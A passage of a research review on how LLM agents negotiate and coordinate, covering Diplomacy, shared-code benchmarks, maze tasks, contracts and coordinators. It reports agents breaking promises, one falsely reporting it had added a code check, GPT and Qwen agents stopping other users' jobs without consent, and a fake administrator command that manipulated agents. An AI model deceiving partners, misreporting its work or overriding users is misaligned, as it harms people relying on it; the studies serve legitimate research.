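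But the researchers tuned one contract-breaker to keep its agreements until the immediate gain from cheating was large and the other agents were too weak to retaliate effectively. Against six punishers, it kept at least 99.7% of its contracts. In the games with peace agreements where it cheated, it first did so on turn 82 of 101, on average, and it won 53% of those games. Across all games, its advantage over the punishers was only 1.7% with peace agreements and 1.0% with detailed contracts.

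Punishment therefore made agents honest for most of the game, though honesty was not always their best choice. Punishing also harmed the punishers, so agents that kept learning might stop doing it. Violations were easy to detect because contracts were exact and every move was public. In ordinary language, an agent may first have to work out what the other promised. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) reuses CICERO's estimates of who gains from a move to spot proposals that are likely to be deceptive.

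### General-purpose language models play Diplomacy

CICERO needed training on thousands of human games, but by 2025 general-purpose models could play Diplomacy without such training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) described the board in text and had each tested model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, closely followed by Kimi-K2, a Chinese open-weight model.

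Negotiating may have held o3 back. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it, a gap that could have been due to chance. Other players stayed friendly to o3 even as it grew, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that it became reluctant to take territory from its allies.

They also used a language model to identify promises and check them against the next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises overall and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The rate depended heavily on what a model had promised:

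| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |

Duffy and colleagues describe these as betrayals and suggest that models break the promises that would most restrict them. Incompetence could explain part of the pattern. An agent can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a correct order, and untrained models often got support orders wrong. The count included failures to act and covered only eight games per model.

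In a separate test, the researchers had Turkey try to win over six hostile players, all run by Mistral Small. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy had very little effect. Lies worked in 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator's command telling the other agents they "must" obey worked in 31%. Opponents have little reason to argue honestly with an agent this easy to manipulate, though the test targeted only one small model.

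Agents' actions also differ from their statements in other games. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found that agents in a sustainability game did not do what they had said they would do next 44% of the time when they had no permission to lie, and 65% of the time when they had it. But at most about 2% of their statements were promises of peace followed by an attack.

Training can change how a model negotiates. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3 to play Diplomacy, rewarding it mainly for gaining supply centres. Each centre earned 1 point, and each message sent before a round of moves earned 0.02 points, whatever it said. One of their two large training runs improved the model's play. They then compared games from early and late in training, and found that asking other players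 questions to gather information reliably distinguished the two. Proposing a pact while secretly planning to attack the same player did not (p = 0.65), so the study gives no good evidence that training made the model more or less treacherous.

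## 2026: whether coding agents can settle conflicts by messaging

Diplomacy players compete, so an agent that breaks a promise may be playing well. Shared code is a better test of whether talking can settle a conflict, because both sides can get what they want. Two developers each ask their own agent for a different change to the same program. The agents work at the same time on separate copies of the code and can message each other. Software then merges their edits, and automatic tests check whether the combined program does what both developers asked for.

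The edits can clash even if the requests are compatible. Git, the standard tool for merging code, compares each agent's copy with the original. If both agents changed the same block of lines, Git reports a merge conflict, and someone must decide what to keep. If they changed different blocks, Git combines the edits without a warning, but the combined code may not work.

### A small example of a clash

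*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Ansible, a program for managing computers. One of Ansible's functions checks whether a name is valid. One developer wants the function to reject names with accented letters, such as "křížek", and reserved words, such as "True". Another wants an option that accepts names with dots, such as "foo.bar", provided each part is valid on its own.

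A single function can satisfy both requests by splitting the name at the dots and applying the stricter rules to each part. But when two copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked without knowing about each other, the first rewrote the rules and left out the option, while the second added the option to the old rules. Each version passed the tests for its own request. Git reported a conflict, and no method of merging the two versions produced code that passed both sets of tests.

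Mediratta and colleagues call such tasks *contradictory*, although only the plans clash. Both goals are achievable, just as two delivery agents that want the same van at 8:00 can both make their deliveries if one of them can wait. In *complementary* tasks, the two changes have to work together. For example, one agent makes a security scanner recognise a type of network switch, and the other makes the scanner choose software labels based on the hardware it recognises. Their code can merge cleanly and still fail if the agents use different names for the switch.

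### Two agents did worse than one

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the 652 tasks in *CooperBench* from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. For each starting version of a library, they wrote a pool of up to 12 features and a single solution containing all of them, which proves they can coexist. Each task takes two features from one pool. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines, but in 77% of tasks the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict.

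Both agents in a pair used the same model, but they worked in separate workspaces and couldn't see each other's edits. The researchers told them that Git would merge their two branches and that they should share exact line numbers early. Each message appeared automatically in the recipient's next prompt. If an ordinary merge failed the tests, the researchers tried keeping both sides' lines wherever they clashed, and then tried using a small model trained to tidy up trivial conflicts. A pair succeeded if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

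| Model | One agent builds both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Pairs of agents built on the two leading models succeeded in about a quarter of the tasks, a little over half as often as one agent that did both jobs. The gap was widest on medium-difficulty tasks. In a later version, Khatua and colleagues add that the best models' pairs failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. Pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same restrictions, compared with three in ten for agents, so dividing the work between two workspaces is not what makes these tasks hard.

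Messages helped at an early stage of merging but made almost no difference to the final results. With an ordinary Git merge alone, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20% of tasks with messages and 14% without. The extra merging methods raised both figures to 28%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern, while the weaker models gained little or nothing at either stage. Messages therefore mainly prevented conflicts that the merging software could repair anyway. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messaging.

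Khatua and colleagues also ran a small test of larger teams on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The tasks came from only three sets, on which pairs did unusually well, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

### Agreeing where to edit but not what to build

Agents were better at dividing up the lines of a file than at agreeing on what the code should do. When an agent stated a plan in its first message, 29.4% of runs ended in a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% when no agent did. The difference held at seven of eight levels of difficulty. Runs that went well also mentioned more line numbers, about 33 on average compared with 23. Agents that avoided conflicts stated a plan about twice for every question they asked, compared with 1.3 times for agents that ran into conflicts. Khatua and colleagues regard the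 questions as a sign of trouble rather than a way to resolve it.

These figures show only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign some agents to open with a plan. The stronger models may both plan earlier and have fewer conflicts. The explanation is still plausible, since a plan helps most if it arrives before the other agent starts editing.

An example from Jinja, a program for filling in text templates, shows what such plans can leave out. One function groups items by an attribute, such as users by city. The first agent had to add an option to make the grouping treat "CA" and "ca" as different. This option had to be off by default, to match Jinja's sorting function. The second agent had to add an option to list the groups in reverse order. Both options belong in the function's parameter list, so the agents had to coordinate.

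The two agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words and agreed on who would edit which part of lines 1161 to 1230. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent put both options in its version. It then reported that the first agent's option was on by default. The first agent didn't object, but the combined program failed.

Khatua and colleagues say that one message about the default would have prevented this, but the first agent had already mentioned the correct default and the reason for it. The exchange still needed a reply that repeated the value, or a check of the second agent's report against it. In Allen's terms from the planning dialogues, the second agent never acknowledged that part of the proposal, so neither agent should have treated it as shared.

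### Expectation, commitment and communication

To find out why pairs failed, Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

| Cause | What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | One agent explained what it was doing, but the other acted as if it weren't | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent didn't do what it had promised, or made promises that its partner had no way to check | 32% |
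| Communication | The agents failed to exchange information they needed, for example by leaving a question unanswered | 26% |

With only 50 runs, chance could easily account for the order of the three causes.

Mistaken expectations often led to duplicated work. In one run, an agent wrote a rule for recognising a type of identifier and warned its partner, partly in capitals, that copying the rule into the partner's branch would cause a merge conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including that rule. The merged program kept the partner's copy, which was wrong, and the tests failed.

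In one run, an agent broke its promise to add a check at lines 100 to 104 but reported that it had added it. Its partner relied on this report, but the check was missing from the merged code. In another run, two agents agreed on the order of two image-processing steps and both expected a clean merge. Git reported no conflicts, but one of the steps was missing from the result. As with the pharmacy agent's promise to return the van, the partner can't verify such a commitment until it is too late to change plans.

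Khatua and colleagues suggest that training contributes to mistaken expectations because models learn to be wary of claims they can't verify. That wariness is sensible when a user might mislead them, but an agent that can't see its partner's branch has to rely on such claims. This is a hypothesis, and it doesn't fit the runs in which an agent believed a false report too readily.

Some pairs did settle their conflicts. In these runs, both agents confirmed how they would divide the work, or they reserved exact line ranges for each other. Occasionally they negotiated, with one agent proposing alternative plans that specified what both would do and the other choosing one. These exchanges were rare and unprompted. Hao Zhu, one of the lead researchers, had expected agents that could speak English to coordinate more closely. Zhu explains in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026)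 that the agents' fluency instead often hid their failure to coordinate.

### Agents that work for different developers

The agents in CooperBench know from the start that they are teammates, but in a large company, an agent may not know that another developer's agent is changing the same function. Mediratta and colleagues built ParallACT, a benchmark for this situation, with 85 contradictory and 70 complementary tasks. They kept a contradictory task only if each reference solution passed its own tests, simple ways of merging the two failed, and a joint solution written for the task passed every test. In complementary tasks, neither reference solution passed the joint test alone, but the two together did.

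They compared several arrangements:

- **One agent, both requests.** A single agent does all the work.
- **Unaware.** Two agents work at the same time, and neither knows that the other exists.
- **Aware.** Each knows that another agent is working on a related request, but they can't communicate.
- **Free messaging.** The agents can also send and read messages whenever they like.
- **Checkpoints.** Their instructions tell them to exchange plans before starting, after each significant change and before finishing.
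- **Both requests known.** Each agent receives the other's request word for word, and the two can exchange messages.
- **Turns.** One agent finishes before the other starts, and the second continues from the code the first left behind.

Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The open-weight models GLM 5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash Next and DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted all 155. Each of these three ran in two coding systems, Claude Code and Codex, which makes six configurations. The table gives the share of tasks in which the final program satisfied both requests, with averages for the open-weight models:

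| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Unaware | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Aware | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Free messaging | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
| Checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 27% | 64% |
| Checkpoints, separate inboxes | 32% | 77% | 28% | 64% |
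| Both requests known | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
| One turn each | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two turns each | 50% | 80% | 52% | 70% |

In most of the messaging setups, the agents wrote to one shared file. In one, each agent had its own inbox, which queued incoming messages.

The two agents usually did their own jobs well. In a further experiment, unaware agents could run the tests for their own requests while they worked. Each agent's edit passed its own tests in 98% of the contradictory tasks, but the merged program passed both sets in only 38%. A single agent with both requests and both sets of tests succeeded in 98%.

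### How much the messages helped

For Opus 4.8, the difference between one agent with both requests and an unaware pair is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 on contradictory tasks and p = 0.02 on complementary ones). The effects of messaging are much less certain. Agents that could message freely succeeded in 10 of the 50 contradictory tasks, compared with 13 for agents that only knew about each other (p = 0.45). Agents using checkpoints with separate inboxes did better than unaware pairs on contradictory tasks (p = 0.04), but this was one of many comparisons, and at least one such result could easily arise by chance. On complementary tasks, agents using any form of messaging did not perform significantly differently from unaware pairs.

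The open-weight results come from more runs and point to a small benefit. Compared with awareness alone, free messaging raised success from 19% to 24% on contradictory tasks (p = 0.002) and from 58% to 66% on complementary tasks (p < 0.001). However, these tests pool six configurations that attempted the same tasks, so the results aren't fully independent. Taken separately, only one configuration improved significantly on contradictory tasks and two on complementary ones.

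Talking also takes extra computation. Mediratta and colleagues measured this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, weighted by their price. On contradictory tasks, an unaware pair running Opus 4.8 used 1.17 times as many weighted tokens as a single agent with both requests. Free messaging raised this to 1.42 times, checkpoints to 1.63, and checkpoints with separate inboxes to 2.23. Pairs that knew both requests used the most, at 2.74 times. The differences were smaller on complementary tasks, where all the messaging arrangements used between 1.3 and 1.45 times as many. With free messaging, the open-weight pairs used 1.30 times as many tokens as a single agent on contradictory tasks and 1.18 times as many on complementary ones.

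When agents worked at the same time, knowing each other's requests made the largest difference. On contradictory tasks, pairs of Opus 4.8 agents that knew both requests scored 56%, compared with 32% for the best ordinary messaging arrangement (p = 0.002), and did not differ significantly from a single agent. This seems to strongly support revealing goals, as in interest-based negotiation.

But the instructions for these pairs differed in other ways too. They told the agents to solve the requests together, and explained that the two sets of changes would be merged and that both requests must hold afterwards. The agents could also use a command that waited up to 90 seconds for a reply. In the ordinary messaging arrangements, an agent was told only that somebody was working on "a related requirement", and wasn't told to make the other request succeed. As Galliers had argued, hearing about a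 goal doesn't make an agent adopt it. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from knowing the other agent's goal and how much from being responsible for it.

### Late reading and agreements that fell through

Mediratta and colleagues examined the message logs of the Opus 4.8 pairs. Agents sent their first message before editing anything in 79% of turns on contradictory tasks and 88% on complementary ones. They had to run a command to see new messages, and most ran it mainly at the start and end of their work. Recipients read only 21% to 23% of the messages before making their own first edit and left about a third unread. More than a quarter of the messages arrived after the recipient had finished.

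Putting each message straight into the recipient's prompt would solve this problem but would probably not be enough to raise success. CooperBench already worked this way, and messaging didn't raise success there either.

Most runs also failed even when the agents reached an agreement. On contradictory tasks, 59% of the conversations produced a concrete agreement about names, data formats or who would edit what. Pairs reached an agreement in 72% of conversations with checkpoints and 46% with free messaging, but checkpoints barely changed the number of tasks they completed. Runs with an agreement succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 24% for runs without one. However, 61% of the runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those conflicted runs succeeded.

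One reason is that Git compares only the text of the edits, so two agents can agree on a design and still conflict when both write it into the same function. Git reports a conflict if they choose different variable names or quotation marks, or list imported files in a different order. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code, leaving it unchanged. Mediratta and colleagues found that these agents often tried to keep their commitments and still failed, whereas Khatua and colleagues described many agents that did not follow through.

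Complementary tasks usually failed in another way. In 53% of the failed runs, the edits merged cleanly, but the agents had chosen different names, parameters or data formats for the interface between their code. Agreeing on the exact interface can prevent this, even if the agents write their code separately. That may be why runs with an agreement did better on complementary tasks, at 75% compared with 57% without one.

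### Naming an owner or taking turns

When two agents are about to edit the same function, they need to agree on who will write it and what it should do. On contradictory tasks, Opus 4.8 pairs that knew both requests assigned the disputed code to one agent in 85% of their conversations. Merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth.

Runs in which the agents named an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% when they didn't. With 48 conversations, that is about 25 successes in 41 runs and 2 in 7, so the second figure is very uncertain. The agents also chose whether to name an owner, and may have done so more often on easier tasks. The drop in merge conflicts is better evidence that ownership helps, because an agent that leaves a function alone can't produce a competing version of it.

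In 15% of the conversations, one agent took ownership of both requests and carried them out while the other withdrew. This in effect returned the pair to the single-agent arrangement. Mediratta and colleagues point out that this can't work for a whole company, since one agent can't do everybody's job.

Opus 4.8 succeeded about as often when agents took turns as when they exchanged messages, with far less computation. With one turn each, the agents succeeded in 54% of contradictory tasks and used 1.18 times as many weighted tokens as a single agent. Pairs that knew both requests and exchanged messages succeeded in 56% and used 2.74 times as many. The open-weight models did clearly better with turns, at 60% compared with 48% (p < 0.001). The second agent doesn't need a description of the first agent's plan because it can read the finished code. In the Ansible example, Opus 4.8 succeeded whenever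 the agents took turns, in either order, and failed whenever two agents worked at once, even when they knew each other's requests.

In 23% of handovers on contradictory tasks, the receiving agent deleted at least half the lines the previous agent had just added. Both requests succeeded in 26% of runs with such deletions, compared with 55% of other runs. The open-weight models also did better on contradictory tasks when the agent with the original request went first, succeeding in 60% of them, compared with 46% when it went second.

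Agents deleted earlier work in 30% of handovers when they could see who had made each change and why, up from 15% without that history. Mediratta and colleagues had expected the history to reduce deletions. Judging by the records, agents often mistook their predecessor's edits for a failed attempt at the task they had been given themselves. Without the history, they were more likely to treat the same code as part of the program and build on it. The history described the past edits but didn't show that another developer had wanted them. Giving each agent a second turn didn't fix this. It used far more tokens and brought no significant improvement for Opus 4.8.

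Mediratta and colleagues argue that taking turns is impractical when hundreds of agents share a codebase, because each would have to wait for all the others. This is true if all the agents share a single queue, but agents that edit unrelated functions don't need to wait for each other. ParallACT uses only two agents, so it can't show how well a separate queue for each disputed function would work.

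### How good the messages were

The two studies differ on message quality. Khatua and colleagues found conversations full of repetition, unanswered questions and false statements about the code. Mediratta and colleagues found that 88% of conversations on contradictory tasks, and 76% on complementary ones, dealt with the code the agents had to share.

Part of the difference may come from the models. CooperBench's agents ran on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and weaker models, while the ParallACT logs come from the newer Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also measured different things. Khatua and colleagues had a language model look for specific faults and quote the evidence for each one. Mediratta and colleagues had a language model judge whether the agents discussed the shared code and reached an agreement. Its judgments matched a human reader's in 90% of 30 sampled conversations.

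The findings are compatible because agents can discuss the right subject without checking what they tell each other about it. The Jinja agents discussed exactly the right function and divided up its lines, but did not correct a false statement about a default value.

### Comparing maps of a maze

Some of these problems come from merging and version control, so a task without code is a useful comparison. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, had 32 language models solve mazes on a six-by-six grid. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents could talk however they liked, but both had to agree to each move, so they could not make the kind of simultaneous edits that cause merge conflicts.

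Davidson and colleagues first tested each model alone, once with a complete map and once with both partial maps. Half the models solved almost every maze with the complete map, and about a third did noticeably worse when they had to combine the partial maps. When two copies of a model each held one partial map, nearly all the models did worse than they had alone, so combining the information was only part of the problem. Small models made by distillation (training to imitate larger models) often had the largest drops in performance.

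One cause was that agents didn't establish what their words meant. In a conversation between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as (row, column) without saying so, and the second read them as (column, row). The start (1,1) and goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so nothing alerted the agents to the mistake. Their disagreement about the walls' positions was a believed conflict, and an explicit convention would have ended it.

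The opening message had a large effect here too. OpenAI's o3 began by defining its coordinates, giving its starting position, describing what it could see and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained only the symbols on its map. When these two models worked together, they covered an average of 77% of the shortest route if o3 spoke first and 62% if GPT-4.1 mini did. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its looser style.

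Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write only the first message before a weaker model took over. This greatly improved the weaker pairs, although o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't have given away the solution. Bringing o3 in after two weak models had been talking for a while helped less. The researchers controlled who opened the conversation, so this result is firmer evidence than CooperBench's figures on first messages that agents should settle their terms before they discuss a plan.

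Some pairs resolved disagreements well. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, Grok 3 mini compared the two maps again and asked whether Gemini agreed, and Gemini accepted the correction. Across many conversations, two copies of the same model disagreed less often than two different models. This matters for shared code because CooperBench and ParallACT report pairs built on a single model, while developers at the same company may well use different models.

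*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same mazes, examines what agents should put in a message. An agent that names only its preferred move doesn't show how sure it is. The paper proves that in a simplified three-message game, agents that exchange only their preferred moves always repeat the first agent's choice, which is wrong in a quarter of cases. Agents that exchange exact probabilities reach the best choice.

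In the mazes, the language models' raw probability estimates were often no more useful to a partner than a bare suggestion, because they were biased. Shi and colleagues corrected the estimates so that, for instance, moves rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time. The pairs then did better with every model tested. Chu-Carroll and Carberry's CORE had used a similar idea, giving each belief a strength, but it assumed that speakers expressed as much confidence as they should.

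### Newer models and what the tests leave out

The figure of about 25% for leading pairs on CooperBench is out of date. In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents working under rules that the system enforced solved 28 tasks in a set of 47, while one agent built on the same model solved 26. Pairs therefore don't have to do worse than one agent, though those in the benchmark's usual arrangement still did.

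Du and colleagues also excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. They report that their own system succeeded on 79% of the remaining 469. If the excluded tasks were broken, the original results understated the abilities of both single agents and pairs. The comparison between the two should be affected less, because both faced the same tasks.

In simulated physical tasks, stronger models also coped better with larger teams. *CoCoBench* (2026) reports average success of 48.8% with two agents, 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed fairly steady, while a small open-weight model dropped from 16.9% with two agents to 7.7% with four. Communication generally helped, but only partly made up for the lack of a central view of the situation. Average success fell much less than in CooperBench's small test, so the harm from adding agents seems to depend on the task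 and the model. None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026.

The researchers chose the tasks in both coding benchmarks because edits were likely to clash, so the results don't show how often agents clash in ordinary work. The agents also couldn't ask the developers what they wanted, or learn over months which colleagues keep their promises. Every task has a solution that satisfies both requests, so neither CooperBench nor ParallACT includes a case like one developer wanting a function deleted and another wanting it extended. The agents or their principals would then have to decide whose goal gives way.

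## 2026: binding promises, common coordinators and fewer messages

Coding agents that exchanged messages in CooperBench had fewer merge conflicts but completed no more tasks. Other researchers have tried to make up for the weakness of free conversation by making agents' promises binding, putting one agent in charge, or settling most questions before the agents start work.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

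An agent that helps first risks getting no help in return. In Diplomacy, agents could punish a partner that broke an agreement, but punishing also harmed the punishers. Reputation is another safeguard, and *CoopEval* (2026) includes games in which an agent meets new partners each round and sees what they did before. But Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, point out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. They tested enforced contracts instead.

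In the game CT-Bench, two agents cross a 4 × 4 board of red and blue squares from one corner to the opposite one. To enter a square, an agent uses up a chip of that colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each has two green chips for the green start and goal squares. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left. Otherwise it scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so if both agents take it, they finish with 20 of their 32 chips and score 140 points between them.

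Without a contract, the agents can promise to pay for each other's squares, but an agent may later refuse or run out of chips. The six language models tested failed to keep 32% of these promises on average. The figure was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for a small Qwen model.

With a contract, the agents first spend up to eight turns negotiating which squares each will supply chips for. In one version, another language model turns their agreement into a list of squares and who supplies the chips for them. If both agents accept the list, a program transfers the chips automatically, and an agent that lacks a chip it agreed to supply scores zero for the whole game. In a second version, the agreement stays in ordinary language, and the other model rereads the negotiation before each move to decide whether the agreement covers that move.

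On boards where each agent needed exactly two chips from the other, the result depended on the form of the contract:

| Arrangement | Games in which both agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract turned into a program | 79% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |

Across all types of board, program contracts raised the joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum (p < 0.001).

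The contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract, although their terms were no less generous than those of the program contracts. Both kinds covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the two agents together needed help with four, so they had to make further deals. Under the ordinary-language contracts they made half as many. Agents under these contracts cited the contract in 94% of their refusals, compared with 74% under program contracts. They seem to have assumed that the contract already covered everything they needed.

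On other boards, one agent could reach the goal alone and the other needed help. Program contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger agent's. The agents were meant to maximise their own scores, so the stronger one could have asked for something in return. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to find contracts that would have benefited the stronger agent and settled for balanced ones. Models that bargain better might therefore be less generous to a partner that needs help. The models tested were small or old by late 2026, and each played only against a copy of itself.

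### Promises about who does what next

Commitments can also help agents that would not cheat, by shortening their conversations. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things. In its main example, two agents have to deliver a crafting table. Agent A has seen the order, but only agent B knows which of them has to make the table.

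Agent A sends a proposal in a compact code, with one part for its own next steps and one for the steps it wants B to take. It might offer to hand over planks and ask B to make the table and put it in a chest. If making the table is B's job, B accepts. Otherwise B counters by asking A to make the table and then hand it over, and A revises its proposal.

When the two parts fit together, each agent owes the other something. Zhu and colleagues write C(x, y, p, q) to mean that agent x owes agent y the result q once p is true. For the planks, the two commitments are

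C(A, B, ⊤, B has received the planks)

C(B, A, B has received the planks, the table is in the chest)

The symbol ⊤ means "always true", so A owes the planks unconditionally. B owes nothing until a program has checked B's inventory and confirmed that the planks arrived, so B doesn't have to take A's word for the delivery.

Zhu and colleagues compared the code with ordinary conversation and with JSON, a common format for structured data, which carried the same information. They trained a small model to use each format:

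| Format | Tasks completed | Tokens generated per task | Median time to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact code | 128 of 128 | 79 | 2.3 seconds |
| JSON | 128 of 128 | 268 | 7.1 seconds |
| Conversation | 128 of 128 | 266 | 7.1 seconds |

A larger DeepSeek model, given only a few examples, completed all 768 tasks with the code and 766 in conversation, so the code's advantage was speed. The JSON messages were as structured as the code but about as long as conversation, and they saved no time.

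Agents also did better when they committed to several steps at once. On types of task they had not seen in training, they succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for agents that committed to one step at a time, and they made about a third fewer decisions.

But an agent can keep a promise that it should not have made. In one experiment, the researchers replaced B's reply with one that assigned the wrong agent to make the table. The agents then made 403 commitments and kept every one, but they failed the original task in all 480 trials.

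### When something unexpected happens

A binding promise can prevent an agent from backing out for good reasons as well as bad ones. Suppose the pharmacy agent signs a contract to return the van by 9:30 or pay a penalty, and then the river bridge closes. With an informal promise, it could explain the delay and offer the parcel agent a later slot. But a program that checks only whether the van is back by 9:30 will charge the penalty anyway. The parcel agent will still be waiting for the van, and the pharmacy agent may refuse to sign such a contract again.

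The contracts in CT-Bench are just as rigid. They name particular squares, so they do not help an agent that must take a different route, and an agent that runs out of chips loses all its points whatever the cause. Wyse and colleagues therefore expect exact contracts to work less well where agents cannot foresee every outcome. They did not test this, because nothing on their boards changes unexpectedly. The Minecraft worlds were static too, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure how hard it would be to revise a long commitment after a change.

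Agents could write exceptions into a contract, but only for events they think of beforehand. If the contract is written in ordinary language, someone interpreting it could allow for an event it never mentions, such as a closed bridge. But ordinary language also makes it less certain what the contract covers, which may have misled the agents in CT-Bench.

### Whether language models bargain rationally

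Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that agents consistently pursue their own interests, which let them prove that some bargaining rules make honesty the best choice. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested that assumption on agents built on two small Llama models.

In the first task, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. The first agent earned 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and the second earned the reverse. Together they could earn a maximum of 400 points if each took all of the good it valued more. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but would earn them only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

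When the agents talked freely, those that reached a deal earned about 75% of the maximum with the smaller model and 76% with the larger, on average no better than an even split. Albayaydh and Zhao then required the agents to make offers in a fixed format, which raised the figure to 84% for the larger model but only to 76% for the smaller. Adding a program that checked each message against the rules made the smaller model's results more consistent and raised its average slightly, to 78%.

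Every negotiation with formatted offers ended in a deal. The scoring program marked three of the smaller model's free conversations (10%) as failures, but the researchers read them and found that two had ended in agreements the program had missed.

The second task was an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. In such an auction, an agent does best to bid exactly what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. With the larger model, the winner bid 90 in all 30 trials. With the smaller model, the winner bid 90 once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

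The item still went to the right bidder every time, so the outcomes alone didn't show the difference. The difference would matter if the bidders' values were closer. For example, a bidder who valued the item at 90 but bid 75 would lose to a rival who valued it at 80 and bid that amount.

The researchers also asked three agents to divide five jobs. The agents agreed in 1 of 24 trials, but the test had design faults, so it provides little evidence about them. The whole study covers two models from one developer, both far behind the best models of late 2026. Even so, the auction result is a good reason to test whether a particular model behaves as a proof assumes before relying on that proof.

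### One agent for every user

Instead of improving the promises between agents, designers can reduce the number of agents that have to agree. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings:

- Researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
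- Programmers want their changes merged before a software release, but there is not enough time to test them all.
- Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so staff have to move somebody else's.
- Friends or colleagues place a group food order or make a group booking, and one of them has a special request.

In the first three settings, agents that could message each other did worse than a coordinator. The figures for computing and software are shares of the best achievable result, and those for the clinic are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one:

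| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator met the special request about twice as often as the team.

Whether messages helped depended on what else the agents could see. Messages helped a great deal with the computing budget, where silent teams achieved only 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, where all the agents could read shared patient notes, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81% of cases, while those that could also send messages succeeded in about 70%.

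The teams failed for different reasons in different settings. In larger teams that shared a computing budget, most agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a team can score well even when some agents ignore other users' wishes.

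With group orders, the main problem seems to have been timing. The special request went to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of runs, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues repeated the failed runs with a rule that blocked agents from ordering while they had unread messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns met the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. Giving one agent the sole right to place the order made almost no difference.

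### Separate agents with better instructions

Separate agents could also beat the coordinator if they knew what the group should prioritize. For the computing budget, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved the results. When the researchers instructed the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

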